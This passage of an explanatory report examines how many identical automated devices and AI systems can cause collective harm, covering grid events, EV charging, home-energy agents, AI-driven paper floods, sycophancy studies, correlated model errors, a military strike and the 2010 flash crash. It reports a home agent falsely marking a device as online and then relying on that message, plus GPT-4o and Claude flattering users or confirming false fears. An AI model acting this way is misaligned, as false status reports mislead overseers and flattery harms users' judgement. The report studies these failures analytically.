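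By 2011 Germany had so many solar panels that the rule had become dangerous. If the grid's frequency reached the threshold in sunny weather, about 9 gigawatts (GW) of solar power would switch off simultaneously, according to the German economics ministry's *Grid-related ancillary services*. That is the output of 9 to 13 large power stations, and the reserve for the whole connected European grid could cover only 3 GW.

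Suppose a surplus of 1.5 GW has pushed the frequency to 50.2 Hz. Switching off one rooftop solar system that produces 5 kilowatts (kW) helps slightly, by removing one part in 300,000 of the surplus. But if all 9 GW switch off, the surplus becomes a shortage of 7.5 GW, two and a half times the reserve.

The technical rules for inverters, the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, already covered many hazards, such as how an inverter should behave during a short circuit. But nobody could have found the danger of many inverters switching off at once when the grid's frequency rises above 50.2 Hz by testing a single inverter, according to *The German 50.2 Hz problem*, a short case study by the testing and certification company DNV. The study also describes a "yo-yo effect", in which inverters that all reconnect at the same moment after the frequency recovers push it over the limit again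 and switch off again.

The problem could stay hidden for years because the frequency rarely rose that high. *Assessment of the System Security with Respect to Disconnection Rules* (2012), by ENTSO-E, the association of European transmission grid operators, found no severe risk in normal operation. The worst ordinary failure it covered, the loss of a cable exporting 2 GW, raised the frequency by about 0.135 Hz. On 13 December 2011 the frequency reached 50.16 Hz without any incident, but that was shortly before midnight, when solar panels produce nothing.

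Devices that disconnect and reconnect automatically can make a grid emergency worse. On 4 November 2006, the European grid split into three parts, and in the part with too much power the frequency passed 50.2 Hz. Wind farms there switched off automatically and came back without anyone controlling them, which brought some areas close to collapse. ENTSO-E judged that with the solar capacity of 2012 the same event would have ended in a total blackout. Experienced operators made this judgement before the detailed simulations they called for. It applies only to a similar split in daylight, when solar panels would have switched off too, because the 2006 split happened at about ten in the evening.

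The German government ordered a retrofit. Local grid operators had to change the settings and pay for the work, and the owners of the panels had to cooperate. ENTSO-E estimated that the retrofit would cover 315,000 installations and take about three years. New installations had used a safer scheme since May 2011. Under the revised rule that DNV describes, all the inverters still respond to the same signal, the grid frequency, but they reduce their output gradually as it rises. If they cut output by, say, 5% for every hundredth of a hertz above 50.2 Hz, the 9 GW of panels in the example would remove the 1.5 GW surplus by the time the frequency reached about 50.23 Hz.

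Spain used the same kind of panels but had avoided the danger. Its small installations switched off only above 51 Hz, and its renewable plants of more than 10 megawatts (MW) switched off at several different frequencies so that they would not all disconnect at once.

Germany also had a problem with low frequencies. Wind farms, biomass plants and other generators with a total capacity of 27 GW would switch off if the frequency fell to 49.5 Hz, according to BMWi. Here even one plant switching off makes the problem worse, because a low frequency means that power is already short. The government extended the retrofit to about 21,000 of these plants.

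Before the retrofit, nobody had been responsible for the panels' combined effect on the grid. Local grid operators had written many of the connection rules to suit their own low-voltage networks, and ENTSO-E complained that it could not effectively control developments that increasingly affected the whole system. It had trouble even finding out how many panels had each setting. But once engineers had identified the problem, they found an ordinary remedy before a blackout happened.

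### Data centres that left the grid

Northern Virginia has the world's largest cluster of data centres, and at least three times since 2024 many of them have suddenly stopped drawing power from the grid to protect their equipment. The North American Electric Reliability Corporation (NERC), which sets reliability standards for the grid, describes the July 2024 event in *Incident Review Considering Simultaneous Voltage-Sensitive Load Reductions*.

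At about 7 pm on 10 July 2024, a device that protects a power line from lightning failed and caused a short circuit. Automatic switches disconnected the line within a fraction of a second, then reconnected it in case the fault had gone. This is standard because many faults clear by themselves, for instance when a branch brushes a wire and falls. This fault was permanent, so every reconnection caused another short circuit, and there were six in all within 82 seconds. Each time, the voltage nearby fell to between 25% and 40% of its normal level for about a twentieth of a second.

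A data centre can run on batteries during a dip like that, switching to them instantly and returning to the grid once the voltage recovers. Some buildings use a flywheel and a diesel engine instead, and staff usually have to reconnect those buildings to the grid by hand. But many data centres in Virginia also had a control that counted dips. When the count reached a set limit, typically three within a minute, the control moved the building to backup power until someone switched it back.

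The dips came at 0, 0.5, 16, 21, 76 and 82 seconds. At the third dip, about 1,260 MW of demand disconnected from the grid and stayed off for hours. The total loss was about 1,500 MW, all of it from data centres, and the utility's equipment did not disconnect any of it.

Each of these settings makes sense by itself, both trying a line several times before giving up on it and moving expensive computers to backup power when the supply keeps dipping. A limit of four dips would have made no difference, because the fourth came five seconds after the third. A limit of five would have kept the data centres connected, since no minute contained more than four. But the designers of the counters would have needed to know the reclosing schedule of someone else's power line to choose five.

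The largest of these events came on the morning of 22 July 2026, when a conductor on another Virginia line pulled loose. The account by Wharton (2026), in *July 22, 2026 Dominion Load Transfer Event*, which includes preliminary findings from the local utility, Dominion, gives the following sequence:

1. At 07:56:09 the line short-circuited. Its switches disconnected it, reconnected it at once and disconnected it again.
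2. At 07:56:25 and 07:56:30 the switches at the two ends tried again and failed.
3. At 07:56:33 data centres drawing 2,970 MW moved to backup power.
4. With so much less power flowing, the voltage on the surrounding network rose.
5. At 07:57:25 and 07:57:30 the switches made their last attempts, then left the line disconnected.
6. At 07:57:40 data centres drawing another 1,099 MW moved to backup power.
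7. Over the next two minutes, automatic equipment and operators brought the voltage down.

Early reports put the loss at about 3 GW. The grid operator PJM, which serves 13 states and Washington, D.C., later raised the figure to about 3.8 GW, and in November PJM (2026) reported nearly 3.9 GW. According to Utility Dive's *PJM eyes data center, crypto reliability requirements* (2026), this was 3.8% of the power PJM was supplying at the time.

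PJM attributes the second wave to the high voltage that the first wave had caused. If so, data centres that left the grid drove others off it in an amplifying loop. But the last attempts to reconnect the line came only ten to fifteen seconds before the second wave, so new dips may have contributed. The findings published in August do not mention counters. Counters would fit the timing of the first wave, which came just after the third and fourth attempts to use the line, but most of the customers were back within 30 minutes, not the hours that would be expected with counters.

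The grid's frequency rose from 60 Hz to 60.047 Hz in July 2024 and to 60.092 Hz in July 2026, but the grid kept running both times. Sensors from Washington to Chicago registered the 2026 disturbance, McLaughlin (2026) reported that day in *Massive disconnect of power roiled largest US electric grid*. PJM restored the balance within nine minutes; the standard allows 30. In *Large Load Risk*, Henry, a regional engineer, notes that existing control systems returned conditions to normal but took longer than usual.

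The margin may be shrinking. The loss in February 2025, about 1.5 GW, matched the one in 2024, and the loss in July 2026 was two and a half times as large. Dominion's two main clusters of data centres can together draw at most about 6.4 GW, so an event confined to them could be up to 1.7 times as large as the one in July. That limit will rise as companies build more data centres. In their account of the July event, PJM and Dominion did not give the size of loss that the grid could not withstand, and without that figure nobody can tell how large the margin is.

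Shalin Savalia, who designs power systems for data centres at Amazon Web Services, explains in POWER Magazine's *3 GW Off PJM, Again* that engineers chose cautious settings when data centres were too small to matter to the grid. They did so because a needless switch to batteries did no harm, while a computer crash could do a great deal. Companies then copied the same designs from site to site. During the event, every building's own log recorded a success because the computers never stopped. Savalia thinks this is why the industry took so long to regard the matter as a problem. NERC mentions similar events with cryptocurrency mines and with oil and gas installations.

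### What carries over to devices run by AI

These cases are evidence about networks of devices, whatever controls the devices. No AI system made a decision in any of them. Many of the data centres in Virginia presumably run AI models, but simple protective equipment moved them off the grid, and it would have done so whatever their servers were running. The German inverters followed a single number in a technical standard.

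Connected devices can respond to an event in the same way too fast for anyone to step in. San Francisco had most of an hour between the surge in requests and the suspension of Waymo's service, but Virginia lost nearly 3 GW within 24 seconds of the first short circuit. A working off switch would not have helped in Virginia, because the devices were switching themselves off.

The comparison is weaker for finding and repairing the fault. An engineer can look up a threshold of 50.2 Hz or a limit of three dips, calculate what happens when every device uses it, and change it. If a learned model controls the device, there may be no such number to look up, and two models that pass the same tests can still react differently to a rare event. Some variety would help here, as it did in Spain. But a company that runs one model in a million homes has a million identical units. An update could correct them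 all overnight, though a faulty one would reach them just as fast. German grid operators, by comparison, had to retrofit 315,000 installations.

In response to the data-centre losses, NERC and PJM both sent the federal energy regulator proposals for new rules in November, according to Patel (2026) in *NERC, PJM Advance Computational Load Reliability Requirements*.

### Cars that charge by price

Protective relays act rarely, but devices that respond to the price of electricity would act together every day, and researchers have long worried about what happens when millions of them do. *Collective effects and synchronization of demand in real-time demand response* (Han, Witthaut and colleagues, 2022) simulates households that each have a battery. A controller compares the current price with a maximum that depends on how full the battery is. If the price is low enough, the battery charges at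 full speed. Otherwise, it powers the household.

This works very well for a single household, where a large battery cuts the average cost of electricity by more than three quarters. The trouble comes from the combined demand of many households. Ordinarily, one family cooks while another is out, so their differences average out. The relative size of the fluctuations shrinks with the square root of the number of households, making it ten times smaller for 10,000 households than for 100. But this requires households to act independently, and they no longer do when they all respond to the same price.

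In the model, a household uses 0.5 kW on average. If its battery charges at 2 kW, it draws 2.5 kW while charging. When all households charge at once, total demand is five times the average, however many households there are. In the simulations without batteries, total demand never reached twice the average. Peaks occur when electricity is cheapest, but also when the price drops a little after a long expensive spell, because by then all the batteries are empty. Power may still be scarce at such times, so charging the batteries could worsen the shortage they are meant to relieve.

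Han and colleagues assume that demand does not affect the price. This is accurate for one household, but if millions of households buy in the same hour, the price in that hour rises. In *Smart Charging Without Rebound Peaks*, Hirth (2026) tested how much this matters for electric cars by simulating 100 German households that share one transformer, using prices and weather from 2025. Half of the households own a car that charges, and can feed power back, according to the hourly price. Hirth measured the peak as the average load in the busiest 1% of hours, adjusted for the extra electricity that the cars use over the year.

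With fixed prices, the local peak rose by 260%, because fifty cars charging at 11 kW draw 550 kW and the whole neighbourhood had peaked at 143 kW without them. When prices responded to demand, the same cars raised the peak by only 5%. Without adjusting for extra consumption, this second increase was about 25%, still far below the increase with fixed prices.

An example with invented numbers shows how the loop works. Suppose that 6 million cars can charge at either 2 am or 3 am. Before any of them charge, electricity costs 4 cents at 2 am and 6 cents at 3 am, and every million cars that charge in an hour add 1 cent to its price. If the cars treat the prices as fixed, all 6 million charge at 2 am. If the prices respond, cars move to 3 am until the two hours cost the same:

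4 + x = 6 + (6 − x), so x = 4.

Four million cars charge at 2 am and two million at 3 am. Electricity now costs 8 cents in both hours, so no owner can save by switching. This is damping feedback, in which a common response weakens the signal that caused it. In Hirth's simulation, the smaller price differences also give owners less reason to follow the price, so charging depends more on their driving habits and solar panels, which differ from house to house.

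However, the national price responds only to the national fleet. If one suburb has many electric cars and the rest of the country has few, the suburb's cars hardly move the price, so they all charge in the same hour. When Hirth put the same number of cars per neighbourhood into only a quarter of the country's neighbourhoods, the local peak rose by about three quarters. If only one neighbourhood has cars, the result is the same as with fixed prices.

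Hirth's review of 38 earlier simulations found that 34 had used fixed prices, and nearly all of these predicted new peaks. All four that let prices respond found lower peaks, but not all of them eliminated the problem. One of the four, which combined 16,191 German local grids with a model of the European market, still had cars adding as much as 40 GW to national demand in single hours.

The field studies in the review look less favourable. Five of the six found a new peak, four of them under tariffs with cheap hours fixed in advance, where the price cannot respond. The loop also depends on electricity retailers, who are not in the simulation. Much trading happens the day before, so retailers have to predict how their customers' cars will react to a price and bid accordingly. Hirth's model assumes that they predict this correctly, but Hirth mentions anecdotal evidence that today's retailers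 do not try. If they get it wrong, the cars face a price that is fixed for the day, as in the model of Han and colleagues.

The two studies therefore reach the same conclusion about how identical controllers respond to a fixed price, but differ on whether prices will stay fixed. Hirth's assumption is more realistic for a large national fleet in a working market. However, his result should not be extended to every device that follows a common signal, because devices' responses affect their signals in different ways. Charging a car raises the price in the cheap hour. In Virginia, the loads that disconnected from the grid raised the voltage, which apparently caused others to disconnect too. The German panels' response lowered the frequency as intended, but too much of it came at once.

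### AI agents in single homes

The chargers and batteries in these simulations follow fixed mathematical rules. *Smart Home Agents Make Capable but Unpredictable Grid Operators* (Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez, 2026), a study from November, put language models in charge instead. It connected nine models to Home Assistant, a widely used program for controlling household devices, and simulated a power cut in a home with an electric car, a fridge, heating and medical equipment. Before the cut, the agent should charge the car, whose battery then supplies the house. During the cut, it should keep the critical devices running, and afterwards it should return everything to its previous state. The agents had four hours' warning, one hour's warning or none. Each model was tested on 15 variations of each case with two sets of instructions, for a total of 810 runs.

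With the original instructions, the best models, DeepSeek and Qwen, repaired 96% and 94% of the faults after the cut, while the weakest, gpt-5-nano, repaired 20%. Many of the failures would be hard to predict from a specification. One agent correctly noted that it should charge the car but did nothing because it overlooked a tool it had. Another switched off the fridge, although it was labelled critical. A third responded to a disaster warning by drafting a bug report. The most worrying failure was a false status message, which would be much more serious on a medical device. An agent that could not reconnect a television plug sent out a message marking the plug as online, and later relied on that message as proof that the repair had worked.

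Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez also had a program rewrite the instructions to improve the agents' scores. In six of the nine models, this saved more of the car's battery at the expense of the critical devices:

| Model | Critical demand met | Car battery left |
|---|---|---|
| gpt-5-mini | 96% → 85% | 16% → 20% |
| gpt-5-nano | 93% → 89% | 6% → 8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95% → 87% | 7% → 15% |
| deepseek-v4.1-flash | 93% → 77% | 15% → 20% |
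| qwen3.8-27b | 84% → 62% | 20% → 28% |
| gemma-4-31b | 96% → 88% | 8% → 18% |

These six models come from four developers, so buying from different suppliers may not be enough to keep devices from behaving alike. One way of improving the instructions shifted all six models in the same direction, though by different amounts.

The study tested one simulated home at a time, so it contains no evidence about the effect of many such homes on a grid. This matters because its scoring rewards behaviour that could cause trouble if many homes did it at once. An agent's preparation score rises the more it charges the car before the power cut, and the study gives reducing the charging rate as an example of a bad decision. If 100,000 homes received the same storm warning and each charged a car at 11 kW, they would add 1.1 GW to a grid that was about to come under strain. Rising prices would not spread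 out this demand, because the agents would be responding to a storm warning, which does not weaken when people act on it. The agents would also all restore their devices when the power came back, and NERC warns that large loads returning together are a separate hazard. A hazard analysis of home-energy agents would therefore have to consider the homes together.

Grid operators could reduce both problems by staggering the charging and the restoration, and four hours' warning gives them time to do so. The agents' mistakes might help a little, because an agent that writes a bug report instead of charging the car adds nothing to the peak, though it fails its household. Unlike correct behaviour that is the same in every home, mistakes that differ from home to home would largely average out across the grid.

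### Scenarios for a grid full of agents

Terrazas and Cotilla-Sanchez studied the smallest unit of such a grid. Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) imagine the whole grid in *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, a study by the German research institute Fraunhofer FOKUS. In their scenario, agents run the devices in each home, bundle many homes into "virtual power plants" that sell electricity, help operate the national grid, and trade across borders. They infer what might go wrong from earlier research, much of it about financial markets, and did not run an experiment or simulate a grid.

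The clearest of four mechanisms is herding among trading agents. A favourable forecast leads some agents to buy electricity, which raises the price slightly. Other agents buy because the price is rising. Trade media report the trend, agents that read the news treat the reports as another reason to buy, and the price rises further until something stops the buying and the price crashes. In the second mechanism, pricing agents learn to keep prices high without any agreement. In the third, a mixture of trend-following, cautious and manipulative agents makes prices chaotic. In the fourth, agents coordinate through signals that people cannot read, and small errors spread into large failures.

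The feedback loop in the herding scenario is the opposite of Hirth's, because a trend-following trader buys more when the price rises, while a car charger buys less. Which effect is stronger depends on how much of the market follows trends, which the scenario does not specify. Darius and colleagues include agents that dampen the trend by trading against it, and stress that even trend-followers may have rules for getting out. Unlike shareholders, buyers of electricity for a given hour must use it in that hour or resell it beforehand, which should also limit a bubble.

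A price crash would cause a blackout only if the agents' trades changed what power stations and devices physically do, faster than the reserve can respond. The study describes such a cascade in general terms but does not specify how many gigawatts would shift or how quickly, and the outcome in Germany and Virginia depended on those two figures. Hardware-in-the-loop testing, which DNV recommends, could supply them. Engineers connect real controllers to a simulated grid, and DNV believes that this would have revealed the 50.2 Hz problem in advance.

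## People and institutions

Engineers can test a real controller on a simulated grid, but they have no equivalent way to test how an editor, a lonely user or an army staff will respond to AI output. The evidence about its effects on people comes from experiments with volunteers, companies' own logs and disputed accounts of things that went wrong. It is weaker than the grid operators' measurements, but some of it is quite detailed.

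### More papers than anyone can check

arXiv is a free online archive where scientists post papers, usually before peer review, and volunteer moderators screen what comes in. Boboris (2026), in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI*, reports that it received 9,869 submissions in September 2016, 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The first doubling took eight years and the second took two. The September 2026 submissions also generated almost 9,000 support tickets for staff and moderators, more than one for every five papers.

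Boboris writes that AI tools are helping to drive the increase, and telescoper (2026), an astronomy blogger, attributes most of it to them. arXiv allows authors to use AI as a tool, and many of the extra papers may be acceptable. Before these tools, the work of producing a paper limited how many one person could submit, so moderators only had to restrain the few people who submitted far more than usual.

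More submissions can overload moderators even if the quality of papers does not fall. Suppose moderators can properly check 100 papers a week, and 80 of the 100 they receive are sound. If AI lets the same authors write twice as many papers of the same quality, 200 arrive each week and 160 are sound. The moderators must then leave half the papers waiting or spend half as long on each. As in the robotaxi queue, the problem comes from the ratio of requests to staff, so a test of the writing model would not reveal it. A developer might measure how well the model drafts an argument or finds a mistake in a proof, and count a higher score as progress, but a better model also helps people submit more papers.

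arXiv has tightened its rules several times. It began to require that review articles and position papers in computer science pass peer review elsewhere first, after a surge of reviews that AI had probably written, according to The Decoder. In May 2026 it announced one-year bans for researchers who submit AI "slop", Cole (2026) reported. A critic quoted in Inside Higher Ed's *Ban on Authors Who Submit AI Content "Welcome but Unenforceable"* (2026) doubted that its staff could police this at scale. On 1 October arXiv limited every submitter to two new papers a month, which Boboris calls a stopgap.

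Even so, submissions reached a record 42,152 in October, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026). That was 4.4% more than in September, compared with average monthly growth of just under 3% over the previous two years. A single month is weak evidence, and nobody knows how many papers would have been submitted without the cap. But the cap applies to the person who submits a paper and not to the co-authors, so a group of five could submit ten papers a month by taking turns. telescoper expects large collaborations to do this.

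Avasthi (2026) objects that how much science enters the record now depends on how much time the moderators have. The cap does treat careful and careless authors alike, and even rejected papers count towards it. However, without a cap, the moderators' limited time would still constrain the archive by causing delays and missed errors. The lasting remedy would be more capacity to check papers, and arXiv says it wants to use the time it has gained to improve its moderation tools.

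SocArXiv, a similar archive for the social sciences, took the blunter step of refusing most papers about AI for about three months from November 2025, to ease the pressure on its moderators and give itself time to write a policy, according to its director, Cohen (2026). It exempted some empirical research on AI in society, but presumably turned away good papers as well as bad ones. Both archives noticed the problem early because they count what they receive. The harm so far is extra work, delay and some lost research, which is far from catastrophic.

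### When people and models learn from each other

AI output can also change its readers' judgements, which can then become training data for another model. Glickman and Sharot (2024), in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*, tested one round of this loop with a simple task. Fifty people saw groups of 12 faces for half a second each and judged whether each group looked more sad or more happy. Exactly half the groups were sadder, but the participants answered "more sad" 53% of the time. A neural network trained on these 5,000 judgements answered "more sad" for 65% of new groups.

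The network exaggerated the bias because the judgements were inconsistent. If a coin lands heads 53% of the time, always predicting heads gives the most correct predictions. When the researchers trained the network on random answers with the same slight bias, it classified every group as sad. When they trained it on accurate answers with that bias, its own bias stayed at 3 points.

Fifty new participants then did the task with the biased network. On each trial they gave an answer, saw the network's answer and could switch. Working alone, they had answered "more sad" 49.9% of the time. This rose to 50.7% in the first block of trials with the network and 61.4% in the last. These figures count only the answers people gave before seeing the network's answer for that trial, so the participants had learned the bias and were not just copying. Participants who worked with other people's answers showed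 no such increase. They also switched less often, on 11% of the trials where the other person disagreed with them, compared with 33% for participants who worked with the network.

Because the correct proportion was known to be half, testing the network alone would have revealed its bias, but not that people adopt it or how quickly. Stable Diffusion, a widely used image generator, had a similar effect. After participants saw its pictures of financial managers, 85% of which showed white men, the share who picked a white man as the person most likely to be a financial manager rose from 32% to 38%.

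The same mechanism can also improve judgement. In another task, people estimated what percentage of moving dots were going to the right, and practice with an accurate algorithm cut their average error from 15.0 to 13.5 points. But people were less aware of a biased algorithm's influence than of an accurate one's, although both influenced them equally. Glickman and Sharot do not know how long the learned bias lasts. They also did not train a second network on the newly biased answers, so the "snowball effect" they describe is an extrapolation from one round.

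In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, partly on the basis of users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning that it pleased users at the expense of good advice. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it as "validating doubts, fueling anger, urging impulsive actions". Even within this one model, several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately produced a bad result when combined. OpenAI believes that together they weakened the training signal that had kept sycophancy in check.

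OpenAI's automated tests had looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update liked it. Some expert testers felt its behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy and went ahead. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the company had seen the problem and changed the model's standing instructions, and on Monday it began restoring the old version, which took about a day. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

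A single-system evaluation could have caught this fault, and OpenAI has since said it is adding one. The user trial is more troubling for people who want to test systems in real use. It put the model in front of real people but gave a misleading result because it measured whether they liked the answers. OpenAI could correct the mistake within days because it controlled every copy of the model and the change was large enough to notice.

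Harm that builds slowly might escape notice. *Who's in Charge* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026), a study led by researchers at Anthropic, used AI models to classify 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. It looked for conversations that could give users false beliefs about reality, take over their moral judgements, or lead them to act against their own values. The risk of false beliefs was severe in 0.076% of conversations, or about one in 1,300. In 0.048%, there were signs that the user had adopted a distorted belief. At that rate, an assistant with 100 million conversations a day would have 48,000 such conversations daily.

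In some cases Claude confirmed a user's fears of persecution, and the user then ended relationships or confronted supposed conspirators. Other users sent messages that Claude had drafted to a partner or relative and regretted it, saying things like "it wasn't me". About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of at least one of the three effects, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

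Users rated these risky conversations above average. Ratings were also above average when a user had adopted a false belief, but far below average when a user had acted on Claude's advice and regretted it. User feedback can therefore reward mistakes that users don't notice. The researchers also examined a preference model, which developers use in training to score an assistant's answers. Although the model had been trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers, choosing the answers it scored highest did not much change how often answers were disempowering on 360 prompts written to invite such answers.

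The study has no comparison group, so it cannot show what these users would have believed without Claude. Some of them already had their suspicions before the conversation. The study also covers only one company's assistant and looks at each conversation separately. In a different sample of conversations, which users had chosen to rate, risky ones became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, but changes in who gave ratings could explain part of the increase. Experiments by Cheng and colleagues (2026) provide better evidence of cause. *Sycophancy and Extended Engagement with Publicly Accessible Generative AI*, a review, reports their finding that agreeable answers can make people less willing to make up after a quarrel while increasing their trust in the AI. None of these studies measures people's influence over institutions, which is the subject of the theory of gradual disempowerment.

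### Ranking by engagement

Social media companies have long used people's reactions as a signal. Their software predicts which posts a user will click on, share or reply to, and puts those first. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2025) compared Twitter's ranking with chronological order. The ranking showed users more posts expressing anger and more hostility towards political opponents. Users did not prefer the political posts it chose.

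*Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2025) reports a ten-day field experiment on how such posts affect readers, run with 1,256 users of X (formerly Twitter) during the 2024 American presidential campaign. Software on the participants' own computers used a language model to find posts that expressed hostility to the other party or to democratic norms, and moved them up or down the feed. Seeing fewer of these posts made people feel warmer towards the other party, and seeing more made them feel colder, in each case by slightly more than 2 points on a 100-point scale.

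A two-point shift is small for one person, but a ranking rule pushes millions of people in the same direction, so the shifts do not average out. The experiment lasted ten days, which is too short to tell whether the effect builds up or fades. It also changed where hostile posts appeared directly instead of switching engagement ranking on and off, so the case against engagement ranking depends on combining the two studies.

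A test of the ranking software alone would measure how accurately it predicts clicks, and the software could score very well while spreading hostility. In this experiment, outside researchers made the correction without needing the company's help. X could make the same change for everyone, but it earns money from attention, so it has a reason not to if hostile posts hold people's attention.

### One model, many decisions

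Variety partly protects institutions from bad judgement. A patient can ask another doctor, and an applicant rejected by one employer can try the next. This protection weakens when everyone consults the same model.

Suppose 10,000 well-qualified people each apply to five employers, and every employer uses screening software that wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. If the five programs make their mistakes independently, an applicant's chance of being rejected by all five is 0.1^5, or one in 100,000, so probably nobody is rejected everywhere. If all five employers use the same model in the same way, they all reject the same 1,000 people. An evaluator who tested each employer's software would find an error rate of 10% in both cases.

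Buying models from different developers only partly protects against shared errors. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the mistakes of more than 350 models. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked wrong answers at random, they would have matched a third of the time on questions with four options, and less often on questions with more. Models from the same developer shared errors more often, but the larger and more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when their developers and designs differed. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes, but those that remain may be harder to avoid by using a different model.

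The study covered test questions and a résumé-screening task, and did not follow real applicants who were shut out of work. Human recruiters also share prejudices, so their decisions would not be fully independent either. Still, no employer in the example could discover the problem from its own records, which show only its own rejections. An inexpensive partial remedy would be for each of the five employers to have staff read a random 10% of the applications it rejected. Someone rejected by all five would then have a 1 − 0.9^5, or about 41%, chance of having at least one application read. About 410 of the 1,000 people would get another chance, provided that the staff did not defer to the software.

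### The school in Minab

Military targeting involves a large volume of output, shared data and people who have to judge that output quickly. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US-Israeli war against Iran, an American strike hit a primary school in the southern Iranian town of Minab. A United Nations mission reported 157 deaths, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Press reports put the number of children killed at about 120.

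In this campaign the Pentagon relied on the Maven Smart System to identify priority targets and help choose weapons, according to senior officials cited in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026). Maven, made by the software company Palantir, combines intelligence data in one program. It reduces planning time from hours or days to minutes, according to Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*.

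Press reports largely agree that outdated information played a part. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) cites reported preliminary findings that the United States was responsible and had used outdated targeting data. According to The Decoder's summary, the Los Angeles Times reported that an analyst had noted changes at the site years earlier, but that others missed the note and the military's systems did not exchange data. Semafor adds that satellite images showed new walls and a separate entrance, but that reviewers with only outdated information would have had little reason to doubt the target.

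The reports differ on how much AI contributed. Semafor's sources blame people. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said that officials, for the sake of "expediency", had ignored repeated warnings to re-verify old intelligence. The platform for developing targets contained alerts about the old intelligence, so by that account the software gave a useful warning that people overrode.

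According to EconoTimes, Bloomberg's investigation in September gave AI a larger role, reporting that Maven had recommended the school site as a target. *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026), published in a partisan newsletter, summarises Bloomberg's account of an unreleased Pentagon review. Officials involved in the review cited flawed intelligence, outdated satellite images, staffing cuts and overreliance on AI. The headline overstates AI's role, since overreliance on AI is only one of the four causes they cited.

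Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, according to Outlook India's *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026). Anthropic's Claude was reportedly part of Maven at the time, but heise online's *Alleged US attack on school in Iran* reports that such a chatbot apparently did not play a decisive role. David Petraeus, a retired American general, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November, according to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026).

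Even if a human made the final decision, how the system worked could have contributed. If a database still lists a school as part of a military base, a program that ranks recorded military sites can work as specified and still propose the school. The officer who approves the strike may be looking at the same record. Testing the program on current data would not reveal this weakness. A tester would have to enter an outdated record, follow it until a strike is approved, and see whether anyone acts on the alert in the time available. Maven reportedly suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day, an average of one every 86 seconds, though many people can review targets in parallel and may have prepared some of them earlier.

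Old intelligence could have misled planners without any AI. Maven may have changed how many targets they could approve in a day and how long they spent on each. Public evidence does not show whether a slower process would have caught the error, or whether officers in a hurry would have skipped the check anyway. If the reports of staffing cuts are right, the military had also lost some of the people whose job was to prevent such mistakes.

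On 12 March, more than 120 House Democrats asked the Pentagon whether it had used AI, including Maven, to identify the school as a target, Air Force Times reported. More than eight months later, the Pentagon had published no findings that answered the question.

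## Markets and groups of AI agents

Markets are a good place to look for harm from interacting software, because programs have interacted there for longer than almost anywhere else. American market regulators explained the crash of 6 May 2010 much faster than the Pentagon has explained the Minab strike. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) and the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) released preliminary findings after 12 days and full findings on 30 September. The CFTC's *Staff Report on May 6, 2010 Market Events* collects both.

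### The flash crash

The trouble began with the E-Mini, a contract whose price follows the S&P 500 index of large American companies. In *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash*, Berman (2010), an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, tracks how many of these contracts buyers were offering to take. Together with the full findings and a statement by the exchange, CME Group (2010), this gives the following sequence:

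1. In the morning there were offers to buy about 100,000 contracts. By mid-afternoon there were fewer than 50,000.
2. At 2:32 pm a large investor began selling 75,000 contracts through an automated program. The program aimed to supply 9% of the volume traded in the previous minute, with no limit on price or time.
3. By 2:40 there were offers for only 15,000 contracts. Over the next four minutes or so they fell to about 1,000, and the price dropped by more than 5%.
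4. At about 2:45 an automatic safeguard at the exchange paused trading in the E-Mini for five seconds. Buyers returned and the price began to rise.
5. While the E-Mini recovered, the firms that normally buy and sell shares all day pulled back. Hundreds of shares and funds collapsed, some to a penny or less.
6. By the end of the day prices were back to normal.

The selling program could create an amplifying loop. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 20,000 contracts change hands in one minute and the program sells 1,800 in the next. If fast traders buy those and resell them to one another, volume may double to 40,000, and the program then sells 3,600, although no longer-term buyer has arrived. *The Flash Crash*, a set of slides on the trading records, reports that 5.1 million contracts changed hands on 6 May, compared with 2.4 million on 3–5 May. Berman says the order went through much faster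 than anyone might have expected, and longer-term buyers could not keep up.

The firms that pulled back had sensible reasons. They told investigators that they had reached their own risk limits, or suspected faulty data because prices were moving so fast. A firm that stops trading when it doubts its data protects itself, but when most firms stop, the remaining sellers have nobody to sell to. Shares in Procter & Gamble were down 23% one minute and 36% the next. Berman was astonished that buyers across the whole market could not come up with $25 million for the shares when they were down 23%.

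The usual signs also gave little warning. Offers close to the current E-Mini price stayed steady for most of the day, and the gap between buying and selling prices stayed narrow even as the price fell. Only the complete order book showed that the offers further down had gone.

Many people blamed high-frequency traders, whose programs buy and sell within fractions of a second. Seventeen such firms accounted for 40% to 50% of the money traded in shares that day, which was about their usual proportion. Berman rejects both the view that they caused the crash and the view that they steadied the market, since they sold as prices fell, along with everyone else.

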